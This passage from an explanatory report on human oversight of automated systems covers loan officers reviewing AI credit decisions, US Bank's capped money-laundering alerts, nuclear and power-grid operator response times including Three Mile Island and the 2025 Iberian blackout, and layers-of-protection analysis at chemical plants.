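When an officer and an applicant shared a hometown, the resulting loss was nearly five times the average gain from officers' review. Officers did not choose their applicants, so selecting people they knew cannot explain this result. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm in the last row to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better. Loans to people with several debts are also more complex, so the result fits the car-loan finding whether or not aversion is the cause.

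In July 2024 the lender began giving defaults the same weight as the number of approvals when evaluating officers. Before then, it had not explicitly counted loan quality. After the change, officers' knowledge of business prospects and family support added more value, and hometown ties did less harm. However, the losses linked to fatigue, algorithm aversion and falling behind colleagues grew. Other conditions may have changed at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

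### How firm are the Chinese results?

Nobody observed what would have happened under the AI's terms, and the average effect is small enough that different assumptions could change its sign. For loans the AI would have rejected, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else, at the average rate on loans approved in the previous month. This puts the AI's average rate at 16.4%, below the 18.2% it suggested, and the officers would look worse if the comparison used the AI's own rates.

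The officers' gain also came mainly from lending more. Their loans were 27% larger than the AI suggested but earned only about 9% more profit, so they probably earned less per yuan lent.

In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu objected most strongly to the assumption that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the AI's terms. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower cannot repay it, the calculation assumes the smaller loan would have failed too, which hides the most harmful kind of human error. Chen and colleagues respond that very few borrowers failed to repay the principal, and that their conclusions hold among loans with a low risk of default. But the lender collects debts partly by contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to apply social pressure, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy, so generous lending might cost more elsewhere.

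The data also cover only approved loans, since privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information on rejected applicants. The study therefore could not count bad loans that the AI recommended but an officer stopped. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject loans the AI has approved. Liu suggested publishing the rejection rate, since the gap would matter little if the rate were under 5%, but much more at 20 or 30%. Officers may also selectively approve borrowers about whom they have encouraging soft information, which would make that information look more valuable than it is.

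### Disagreeing at the right time

Reviewers add nothing if they always agree with the machine, and they may add mistakes if they often disagree. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested what helps people disagree when the machine is wrong. In their field experiment, people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much applicant information evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The combined decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four conditions.

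Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped people notice when those reasons did not fit together, such as when a recommendation to approve a loan rested on factors that mostly pointed to default. This made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The main benefit was fewer rejections of borrowers who would have repaid, without a significant increase in loans that went bad.

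According to Lu, the experiment varied the information the officers saw, although the university's article describes them being encouraged to question the AI. The experiment therefore supports showing people the algorithm's reasons, but it is not evidence that telling them to be sceptical would work.

Explanations seem to help most when the reviewer has something to compare them with. In a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about applicants and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias. But Yang, Bauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people adjusted too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when these came with explanations.

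### When the reviewer changes who listens

A reviewer can also affect what happens after the decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. They trained an AI on about a million past loans to predict defaults and recommend whether to invest. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then after seeing the AI's risk rating, and made the final recommendation. They earned €10 for each correct answer among two the researchers picked at random.

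The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their accuracy was 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.23). Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so exactly one was right whenever the two disagreed. The bankers were therefore right in about 45% of disagreements and the AI in about 55%. With so few bankers, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points in accuracy to a gain of about 2.

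The researchers then gave advice to bank customers who had money to invest and had already made a first choice. They told each customer, at random, that the advice came from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups received the same advice. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked on it with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for risky loans. Telling customers that an AI had helped the banker made no significant difference, which suggests that the effect did not come from a belief that people and AI are better together. A further online experiment, in which everyone received identical advice, suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the human adviser.

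Customers in this experiment earned more because they followed advice that was mostly good. Seven of the ten recommendations were right, whether they came from the AI alone or from a banker working with it. The banker made the advice more persuasive but not measurably more accurate. If the advice had been bad, the same trust would have increased customers' losses. A bank that adds a person to reassure customers therefore still has to measure whether that person catches errors.

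### Two kinds of hard case

These experiments are more consistent than their headline results suggest, partly because they tested different things. The car lender replaced people with a machine, Costello and colleagues gave people more freedom to depart from one, and the other studies examined people working with a machine's output. People who make worse decisions than a machine on their own can still improve its decisions if they have information it lacks and intervene only when that information matters.

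Cases can also be hard in two different ways. Some are hard because many recorded facts interact, as when a borrower has several debts, a low credit score and an unusual income. Machines tend to do better on these. According to Chen and colleagues, Liu's earlier study of another Chinese small-business lender found that loan officers used less of the recorded information than a machine, combined it in simpler ways and gave too much weight to whatever stood out. Other cases are hard because the file lacks an important fact. A person can telephone the borrower or ask about a lawsuit, which explains why extra discretion helped with companies that had almost no public presence.

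A model's uncertainty does not distinguish the two. A lender could instead send a case to a person when the model is uncertain and the person can get information the model lacks. To check whether this works, it could let the model decide a random share of those cases, as the car lender did with all its applications, and compare the results.

However, incentives can outweigh knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that officers from a borrower's hometown did more harm, even though they may know more about the borrower. Pay and targets are therefore part of the design of human review. Workload is too, because the same officer may review an application less well at a busy hour.

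### Money-laundering alerts at US Bank

Banks use tiered review to detect money laundering. Software monitors transactions and raises an alert when activity looks unusual enough to meet a set threshold. Most transactions don't trigger an alert and go through without anyone seeing them. When there is an alert, an investigator decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency.

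US Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the United States, set that threshold to suit the size of its staff. The main source is a statement of facts that the bank's parent company accepted in a settlement with the US Justice Department. The bank's software, SearchSpace, had two tools. One scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The other applied 22 rules, called queries, to detect particular signs of suspicious activity.

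The bank configured the first tool to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, rather than to send every transaction above a certain score for review. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. Under this system, whether a transaction raises an alert depends on how unusual the other transactions are that month. If the number of highly unusual transactions doubles, the bank still reviews only the top 500, and some transactions that would have raised an alert the month before no longer do.

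The bank's usual justification was that investigators' time was better spent on the queries, which found more suspicious activity. This justification would have been reasonable if the bank had investigated the queries' results, but it also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. In June 2013 its report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. Another rule blocked new query alerts on an account for 90 days after its last alert, however suspicious the new activity was. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) reports that a limited review of three queries found about 6,900 alerts worth investigating that this rule had suppressed.

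For much of this period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. In December 2009 the head of its anti-money-laundering programme warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and asked to discuss hiring. A second request followed in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two more investigators.

### How testing below the threshold works

A bank can count how many of its alerts lead to reports, but this shows nothing about the transactions that never raised an alert. Below-threshold testing examines some of them:

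1. The bank takes a sample of transactions that fell just short of the threshold.
2. Investigators review them as if they had raised alerts.
3. The bank calculates the share that leads to a suspicious activity report.
4. If the share is high, the bank lowers the threshold and tests again just below the new one.

US Bank had done such tests since at least 2007. By October 2009, it had tested 47 items that year from within 10% of the threshold, and 17 had led to reports. The internal memo gave this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. Even this small sample was enough to show that, allowing for chance, the true rate was probably between a quarter and a half.

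Later results were worse. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that the rate had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year for the four queries tested. FinCEN gives an overall average of 50%. At that rate, investigators needed to review two more alerts to find one more case to report. The false-alarm problem described earlier, in which nearly every alert is false, therefore did not justify stopping at this threshold.

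Some staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank did not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the testing instead. The minutes recorded a false reason, which was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half crossed the threshold, and did not account for the delay before review. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason partly because the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, might read them.

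The regulator had also recommended an independent check of SearchSpace. The bank had the employee who managed the system write the assessment. It asked a colleague to sign it but assured the colleague that signing did not mean validating anything, so the second person added no independent safeguard.

### What the bank had missed

A new head of the programme ordered an end to the limit on the first tool soon after arriving in 2012. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit with a fixed score, but chose one that would still produce about 500 alerts a month. The caps on queries stayed until 2014, when a new examiner from the regulator found evidence of them.

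The bank later re-examined six months of transactions from before it fixed each problem. This produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering $719 million of transactions. Some of these resulted from the bank's failure to monitor Western Union transfers by people without accounts, rather than from the caps. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering more than $318 million, to the suppression of alerts.

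About 9% of the additional alerts led to reports, far below the 30–80% in the earlier tests. These rates are compatible because the tests sampled only transactions just below the threshold, where suspicious ones should be most common, while the later review covered a much wider range. Testing just below the threshold can therefore show that it is too high, but a bank that wants to know how much suspicious activity it is missing also has to sample further down.

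Both figures measure how often investigators found a transaction suspicious enough to report, and the bank may never learn whether those transactions were illegal. US law required US Bank to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, regardless of what the reviews cost. The bank could therefore use a calculation of whether review pays to decide how to organise the work, but not whether to do it.

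In February 2018, US authorities announced $613 million in penalties against U.S. Bancorp, according to Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). By then the bank had spent more than $200 million on improvements, and 228 of its staff investigated alerts as part of their jobs.

More alerts would not have solved every problem. Most of the money from Scott Tucker's illegal payday-lending business, which took in more than $2 billion between 2008 and 2012, passed through accounts at US Bank. In April 2011 SearchSpace flagged cash withdrawals from an account linked to Tucker's brother, and an analyst asked the local branch to explain them. A branch employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". Tucker's accounts brought in about a tenth of the bank's profit in the Kansas City area that year. With a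 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert without filing a report, before the manager of the Tuckers' accounts had replied. The manager's reply did not explain the withdrawals.

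## Nuclear reactors and power grids: how much time an operator needs

US Bank's investigators had weeks to decide about an alert, and an airline crew has about half a minute to avoid another aircraft. Operators in a nuclear plant or an electricity control room can have anywhere from seconds to hours, depending on the fault. Nuclear regulators expect designers to prove that operators will have enough time to act, and to automate any action that cannot wait. Spain's electricity grid relied on people to switch some of its voltage controls by hand, and they had about a minute to do so on 28 April 2025.

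### How a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor's protection system continuously measures quantities such as the rate of fission and the coolant's temperature, pressure and flow. If one of them passes a set limit, the system automatically trips the reactor, meaning it stops the chain reaction. In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold rods of neutron-absorbing material above the core. The protection system cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds. A power failure also releases the rods and shuts the reactor down.

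Many plants measure each quantity with four separate channels and trip the reactor when any two pass the limit. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of being wrong at a given moment, independently of the others. A false trip requires at least two wrong channels, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,700, and missing a real problem requires at least three, which has a chance of about 1 in 250,000. The original MCAS acted on one sensor, so it had no such protection. But these figures are far too optimistic if one mistake can affect several channels, as when a technician calibrates all four incorrectly.

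A tripped reactor is safe only while it is being cooled. Radioactive decay in the fuel produces about 6% of the reactor's full heat output just after shutdown and more than 1% an hour later, so other automatic systems start emergency pumps. Operators can trip the reactor or start the pumps themselves, but the automatic actions do not need their approval.

### The 30-minute rule

The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), states that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a plant's safety system starts. If a fault develops faster than that, the safety system should start automatically and work without human help.

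The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has a similar rule for existing reactors. Designers must make safety functions automatic or passive, so that "operator action to initiate safety systems is not necessary within 30 minutes" of the triggering event. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to safety analysis leaves more room for judgment. Analysts should not assume that operators will act until a conservative period has passed, which "may be 30 minutes for control room actions or 60 minutes for field actions" (work done at the equipment).

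WENRA counts the period from the original event, while Britain's ONR counts it from the moment the plant alerts the operator. If a leak begins at noon and the first alarm sounds at 12:10, WENRA's period ends at 12:30 and ONR's at 12:40.

ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic study of how long operators take. The rule is meant to make engineers build safety systems large enough to work without operators, for example with enough cooling water to last. It is based on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand what is happening.

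ONR allows exceptions where those conditions do not apply. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already concentrating on the load, and the right response is always to stop the crane, so a safety case can assume a much faster reaction. Older plants may also rely on operators to act early if the owner can show that automating that action is not reasonably practicable.

### Time available against time required

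The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no fixed period. Under NRC (2016) guidance, a company that wants to count on a manual action in its safety analysis has to show that operators can complete it in time:

1. Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant would behave during the fault.
2. Analysts split the task into parts, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and starting a pump, and estimate the time required.
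3. They add a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time an operator would need to recover from any single plausible mistake.
4. A separate team checks the estimate.
5. All the plant's crews perform the task in real time in a simulator of their own plant.

The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and every crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. Suppose 30 minutes are available, the estimate is 16 minutes and the margin is 9. Five crews take 12, 14, 15, 16 and 22 minutes. Their average of 15.8 minutes is below the estimate, but the slowest crew's time plus the margin is 31 minutes, so the action fails the test. The company then has to change the design or the procedure, and the NRC advises considering automation if no manual approach works.

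The NRC looks more closely at an action when the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes. It also expects companies to keep checking that crews can perform the action, since changes to equipment or training can invalidate earlier results. A US industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, provides minimum response times for deciding whether an action can be manual or must be automatic, according to GlobalSpec. The NRC warns that researchers validated these times on analogue controls, so they may be wrong for digital ones.

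Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds. That assumption would probably have failed a test like this, especially since the NRC expects tests for failures of digital protection systems to include faulty displays and controls. But crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong, so they may respond faster than they would on an ordinary night shift.

### Three Mile Island

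At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened, and the protection system tripped the reactor, all within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours.

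The control panel's light for this valve showed only whether the valve was receiving a signal to open. When the signal stopped, the light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure triggered the high-pressure injection system, which pumped about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling circuit. This was the right response to a leak, but about two and a half minutes later the operators shut down one of the two pumps and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

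They did so because of the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the circuit. It normally holds water with steam above it. The operators had learned never to let it fill completely, because without the steam they would lose control of the pressure. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor, so they used the level in the pressuriser as a guide. But the open valve was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit pushed water up into the tank. The level there rose while the reactor was losing water, and the operators thought the circuit had too much.

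Other instruments could have shown the operators their mistake. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so a high temperature there seemed normal. Gauges for the tank that collected the escaping coolant were on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. Someone had also left valves closed on the backup water supply to the steam generators, and the operators took eight minutes to notice.

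A supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift suspected that the relief valve was leaking, and at 6:22 a.m. the crew closed another valve in the same line to stop the leak. By then, the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted. The plant released little radiation, but the clean-up took 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the injection system running. In most of the earlier cases, the loss from reversing a correct action (G in the review rule) was small, such as a delayed trade or a lost loan, but here the plant lost its reactor.

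The commission also blamed the training, the procedures, the control room and the failure to learn from an earlier incident. In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, where operators with similar training had also cut off the injection. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the leak in about 20 minutes, before it did any damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned in early 1978 that operators needed new instructions, but the company had not sent any by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island.

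### When operators may switch off a safeguard

Under current British principles, operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel its correct action. For the first 30 minutes, they should be unable to turn off or turn down a working safety system while the protection signal remains active. At Three Mile Island, this rule would have kept the injection pumps running at full flow, because the low pressure that triggered them persisted.

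The 30 minutes would not have been long enough for the crew to find the leak, which took them well over two hours. ONR warns that time is never the only influence on an operator's performance and may not be the most important one. In this accident, the rule would have helped mainly by preventing a wrong action while the crew did not understand the fault.

Operators also need some authority to correct automation. WENRA requires that the protection system "shall not prevent operators from taking correct actions" if these become necessary. ONR agrees that operators must be free to restore a safety system that fails to start, or starts and then stops. They may also need to limit a system that is working, because injecting cooling water can be harmful in some faults. If a tube leaks inside a steam generator, high pressure pushes radioactive water out of the cooling circuit, so operators eventually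 have to reduce the injection flow.

Operators who override a safeguard usually believe it is wrong, as the crew did at Three Mile Island. The NRC responded by making the decision to override depend on measurements. Within days, it told owners of similar reactors to keep the injection running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50°F below its boiling point, unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over. It later required instruments that showed this margin directly, and others that showed whether relief valves were actually open.

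Preventing people from overriding a system is only safe if its signal is reliable. If Boeing had applied the British rule to MCAS, the pilots could not have stopped it, because the faulty sensor kept triggering it. The rule suits reactors better because several independent channels have to agree, and half an hour of unnecessary cooling usually does little harm compared with half an hour without needed cooling.

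### Why voltage rose in Spain

Electricity grids can fail much faster than reactors. According to the National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012), a disturbance can make a grid unstable within seconds or tens of seconds. Operators may respond to a familiar problem within a few minutes but can need 15 to 30 minutes for a new one.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, for up to 16 hours in some places. It was the first on the European grid in which rising voltage caused a cascade of disconnections. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel published its 472-page final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises it.

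Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is the power in an alternating-current system that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded.

In the half-hour before the blackout, power on the grid twice swung back and forth. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, attributes the first oscillation to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second was a known pattern in which the grids of Spain and Portugal swing against those of eastern Europe. Operators reduced exports to France and reconnected transmission lines, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). Both measures helped reduce the oscillations but left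 the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Because the voltage was low during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power and are unrelated to nuclear reactors.

The final stage took less than 90 seconds:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise quickly; over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
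| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic load shedding cuts off some customers |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
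| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

### Which controls were manual

The grid had both manual and automatic voltage controls, and most of them did too little. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a media briefing on the findings, describes the main weaknesses, and Bialek adds the transformers' delays to these.

| Control | How it operated | What happened |
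| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional power stations | Automatically and continuously | Several absorbed less reactive power than the rules required |
| Wind and solar plants | At a fixed ratio to the plant's output, whatever the voltage | They absorbed less as their output fell |
| Shunt reactors | By hand | About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32; operators could not connect the rest in time |
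| Adjustable transformers | Automatically, with deliberate delays | They reacted slowly |
| Overvoltage protection at power plants | Automatically, in some cases with no delay | It disconnected one plant after another |
| Load shedding | Automatically, when the grid's frequency fell | It worked as designed but could not stop the collapse |

The briefing names the "processing time" of manual switching as a cause but gives no figure for it. Operators had only 57 seconds between the start of the rapid rise and the disconnection near Granada. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025, since updated) cites the final report's conclusion that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Manual emergency switching would have failed the first step of the NRC's method, because it required more time than was available.

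But operators had much more time to prepare. Voltages had been unusually variable since the morning, and at about 10:30 high voltage had disconnected some large electricity users. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that grid operators elsewhere often respond to such signs by starting hydroelectric plants that can control voltage quickly. A person could have made that decision two hours before the collapse. EPRI, a US research institute, wrote the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with an interest in how investigators judge the grid operator.

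EPRI also counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. The software that checks a grid for risks typically runs every five or ten minutes, so several quick changes can leave operators relying on an outdated analysis. Operators commonly wait between actions to see what each one does, so acting faster would not necessarily have been better.

### How automatic disconnections spread the failure

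The wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. The ratio is tan(arccos(pf)), where pf is the power factor, or about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98. When the large plants reduced their output by 500 MW, they therefore absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power.

The transformer near Granada disconnected next, cutting off plants that had been absorbing another 165 megavars of reactive power. The voltage rose further, and more plants reached their limits and disconnected, each leaving the rest of the grid with more reactive power to absorb. Load shedding, which is designed for a shortage of generation, made this worse because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines and so raises the voltage.

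Disconnecting protects a plant from damage and leaves it in a safe state. The grid has no equivalent safe state, because it must continuously balance supply and demand and keep voltage stable. Each protection system responded to local conditions, and their combined actions caused the blackout that the grid's other controls were supposed to prevent.

Some plants also disconnected earlier than they should have. The panel found protection settings below the required limits, and some that had no delay to let a brief spike pass. Even with correct settings, Spain's rules left little margin, because they allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts but required some plants to stay connected only up to that same voltage. The usual upper limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kilovolts.

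The official scale for grid incidents was not designed for a failure as fast as the one in Spain. High voltage counts as a violation only after 30 seconds, and the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a legal blog that reproduces part of the final report.

### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended that shunt reactors be controlled automatically, that generators, including wind and solar plants, respond to voltage wherever possible, and that Spain keep to the 420-kilovolt limit. It also recommended that grid operators be able to see their reactive power reserves in real time and that they check the protection settings of power plants. The panel cannot enforce its recommendations, but Spain has already begun authorising renewable plants to control voltage, according to Bialek.

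Other countries' experience supports automatic switching. France uses it for about half of its comparable equipment, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession after a seven-second fault, which helped prevent a collapse. EPRI cautions that badly chosen settings can cause excessive switching or new voltage problems.

Automatically switched shunt reactors might still have acted too late in Spain. Just before the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was only 417.9 kilovolts. A shunt reactor there set to connect at 420 kilovolts would not have connected before the first large disconnection. The transformer's protection reacted to a voltage measured elsewhere in the local network, which operators of the main grid do not normally monitor.

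Albustami and Taha propose software that would estimate the voltage at each plant's protection system and warn operators which events could start a cascade. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-point grid that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout, it identified every event that caused a further disconnection within the period studied. They have not shown that it would work in a real control room, where data on protection settings may be missing or wrong, although the method can allow for some uncertainty. Operators would get the warning while they still had time to act, and fast automatic controls would handle the final seconds.

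### Who was responsible?

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the companies involved blame each other. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, said the final report showed that it "did not fail". It cited at least nine incorrect disconnections and conventional power stations that had not absorbed enough reactive power. According to Red Eléctrica, simulations by other panel members showed that the blackout would not have happened if those stations had absorbed more.

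The power companies' association, aelēc, commissioned a report that blamed Red Eléctrica for poor management and for having too little capacity to absorb reactive power (Strategic Energy, *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelēc report*, 2025). EPRI's review did not formally assign blame, but it noted that fewer power stations able to control voltage were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025. In recorded calls, Red Eléctrica's operators said that southern Spain had too few such stations and that the market's ranking of plants by price made it harder to add more.

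A Spanish government committee faulted both Red Eléctrica and the power stations it had scheduled to control voltage. One of the ten stations broke down the day before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it in time, Balkan Green Energy News reports. Several of the others did not respond adequately to instructions, and some produced reactive power when they should have absorbed it.

These accounts are more compatible than the companies suggest. Better performance by the power stations might have prevented the blackout, but so might an extra power station in the south or a lower voltage limit. Even if one of these changes would have been enough, the other failures may still have contributed.

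Rising voltage linked the nine disconnections, and each one made the next more likely. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single component, but planning for one failure at a time could not show whether the grid was safe. Red Eléctrica's argument that nine losses went far beyond this planning is therefore also weaker than it sounds, because the losses were not independent.

In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC, opened an investigation into Red Eléctrica for alleged "very serious" infringements and into power companies for alleged "serious" ones, according to Bialek.

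## Chemical plants: how much protection an operator's response to an alarm provides

Nuclear regulators want proof that operators have enough time to act. Engineers at chemical plants and refineries also estimate how often operators will fail, then multiply this rate by the failure rates of the plant's other safeguards. They usually assume that an operator who receives an alarm will fail to stop the problem 1 time in 10, which is an h of 90% in the review rule. A plant can easily fall short of that 90%, as accidents at a Welsh refinery in 1994 and an English fuel depot in 2005 show.

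### The operator acts before the automatic shutdown

A heated vessel that could burst under too much pressure might have four layers of protection:

1. Normal control: a computer adjusts the heating to keep the pressure near its target.
2. Alarm and operator: if the pressure passes a set level, an alarm sounds and the operator turns down the heating.
3. Automatic shutdown: at a higher pressure, a separate system cuts off the heating by itself.
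4. Relief valve: at a higher pressure still, a valve opens and releases some of the contents, often to a flare that burns them.

In a chemical plant, the automatic shutdown backs up the operator, whereas in most of the earlier cases a person checked a machine. The operator responds first because a small adjustment may be enough to keep the plant running. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a conference paper on process safety, argues that operators can be a great safeguard because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown.

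### Multiplying the layers

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with how often a fault occurs and multiplies this by the chance that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = fault frequency × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Suppose the normal control system develops a dangerous fault once in 10 years, the operator fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10, and the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or one accident in 10,000 years. Without the operator there would be one accident in 1,000 years, and without the automatic shutdown one in 100. If the company's limit were one accident in 100,000 years, it would need another layer, such as a relief valve that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

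Nobody can check a figure like 10,000 years against experience, so the result is only as good as the numbers that go into it. Training slides in Aqua Energy Expo's *Basic Introduction to SIL Assessment using Layers of Protection Analysis LOPA* (2023) give the example of a distillation column that loses its cooling water four times a year. The column can rupture and cause a fire only if four things go wrong:

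| What goes wrong | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| The column's design cannot withstand the loss of cooling | 0.004 |
| The operator does not respond to the alarm and stop the process | 0.15 |
| The relief valve fails | 0.1 |
| The escaping vapour meets a source of ignition | 0.3 |

Multiplying these by four gives one fire in about 14,000 years. Most of the calculated protection comes from assuming that the column will survive 249 of every 250 losses of cooling. If it survived only 24 of every 25, fires would be ten times as frequent. The operator's 15% failure rate matters much less, since lowering it to 10% would reduce fires by only a third.

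### Why operators get a credit of 1 in 10

Engineers call each tenfold reduction in risk a credit. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether an operator's response to a particular alarm qualifies for one credit, meaning a failure probability of 0.1. The tool can also indicate that the response might qualify for more than one credit, but not as many as two, which would mean a failure probability of 0.01.

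One reason for this caution is that a lower failure rate is hard to prove. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) states that a company must validate the failure rate it claims for each layer, and calls measuring human error at a site troublesome. A crew would have to respond correctly to 29 alarms in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1 time in 10, and to 299 in a row to show that it fails less than 1 time in 100. A fault that occurs once in 10 years will never provide that many real alarms, so most of the evidence has to come from drills.

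Even the single credit has conditions. Course slides from Purdue University list the first four below, and The Petro Solutions, a trade blog, explains the fifth:

- An alarm alerts the operator. A reading on a screen that someone might notice does not count.
- Someone is always present where the alarm sounds.
- The operator has a procedure for this alarm and training in how to respond.
- About 20 minutes remain before the danger becomes real, a somewhat shorter period than nuclear regulators expect.
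- The alarm does not depend on the sensor, wiring or valve whose failure caused the problem.

The Purdue slides also count the operator as a safeguard only once in each accident scenario. Three alarms that reach the same person do not reduce the risk a thousandfold, because one misunderstanding can make all three ineffective, as happened with the three Revlon approvals.

Some companies give operators no credit at all. This is the safer assumption where the conditions are in doubt, but in the example of one accident in 10,000 years, the company would have to find another tenfold reduction elsewhere.

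### When the alarm and the shutdown share a sensor

Multiplying the chances of failure is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown both read the same pressure sensor, which is stuck 1 time in 200. Each layer is as reliable as before, so the sensor accounts for half of the shutdown's failures and a small share of the operator's. The chance that both layers fail is now:

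s + (1 − s) × a × b

Here s is the chance that the shared sensor is stuck (0.005), and a and b are the chances that the rest of each layer fails while the sensor is working: about 0.095 for the operator (a) and 0.005 for the shutdown (b). The chance that both layers fail is about 0.0055, compared with 0.001 if they were independent. The expected accident rate is therefore about one in 1,800 years instead of one in 10,000. More operator training would barely help, because the chance of both layers failing cannot fall below 0.005 while they share the sensor.

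The effect is worse if the normal control system also uses that sensor, because a stuck reading can then cause the fault as well as hide it. If 1 in 100 control faults began this way, one such fault would occur in 1,000 years, and neither the alarm nor the shutdown would be able to respond. These faults alone would cause ten times as many accidents as the original calculation predicted for all faults.

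### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a missing padlock

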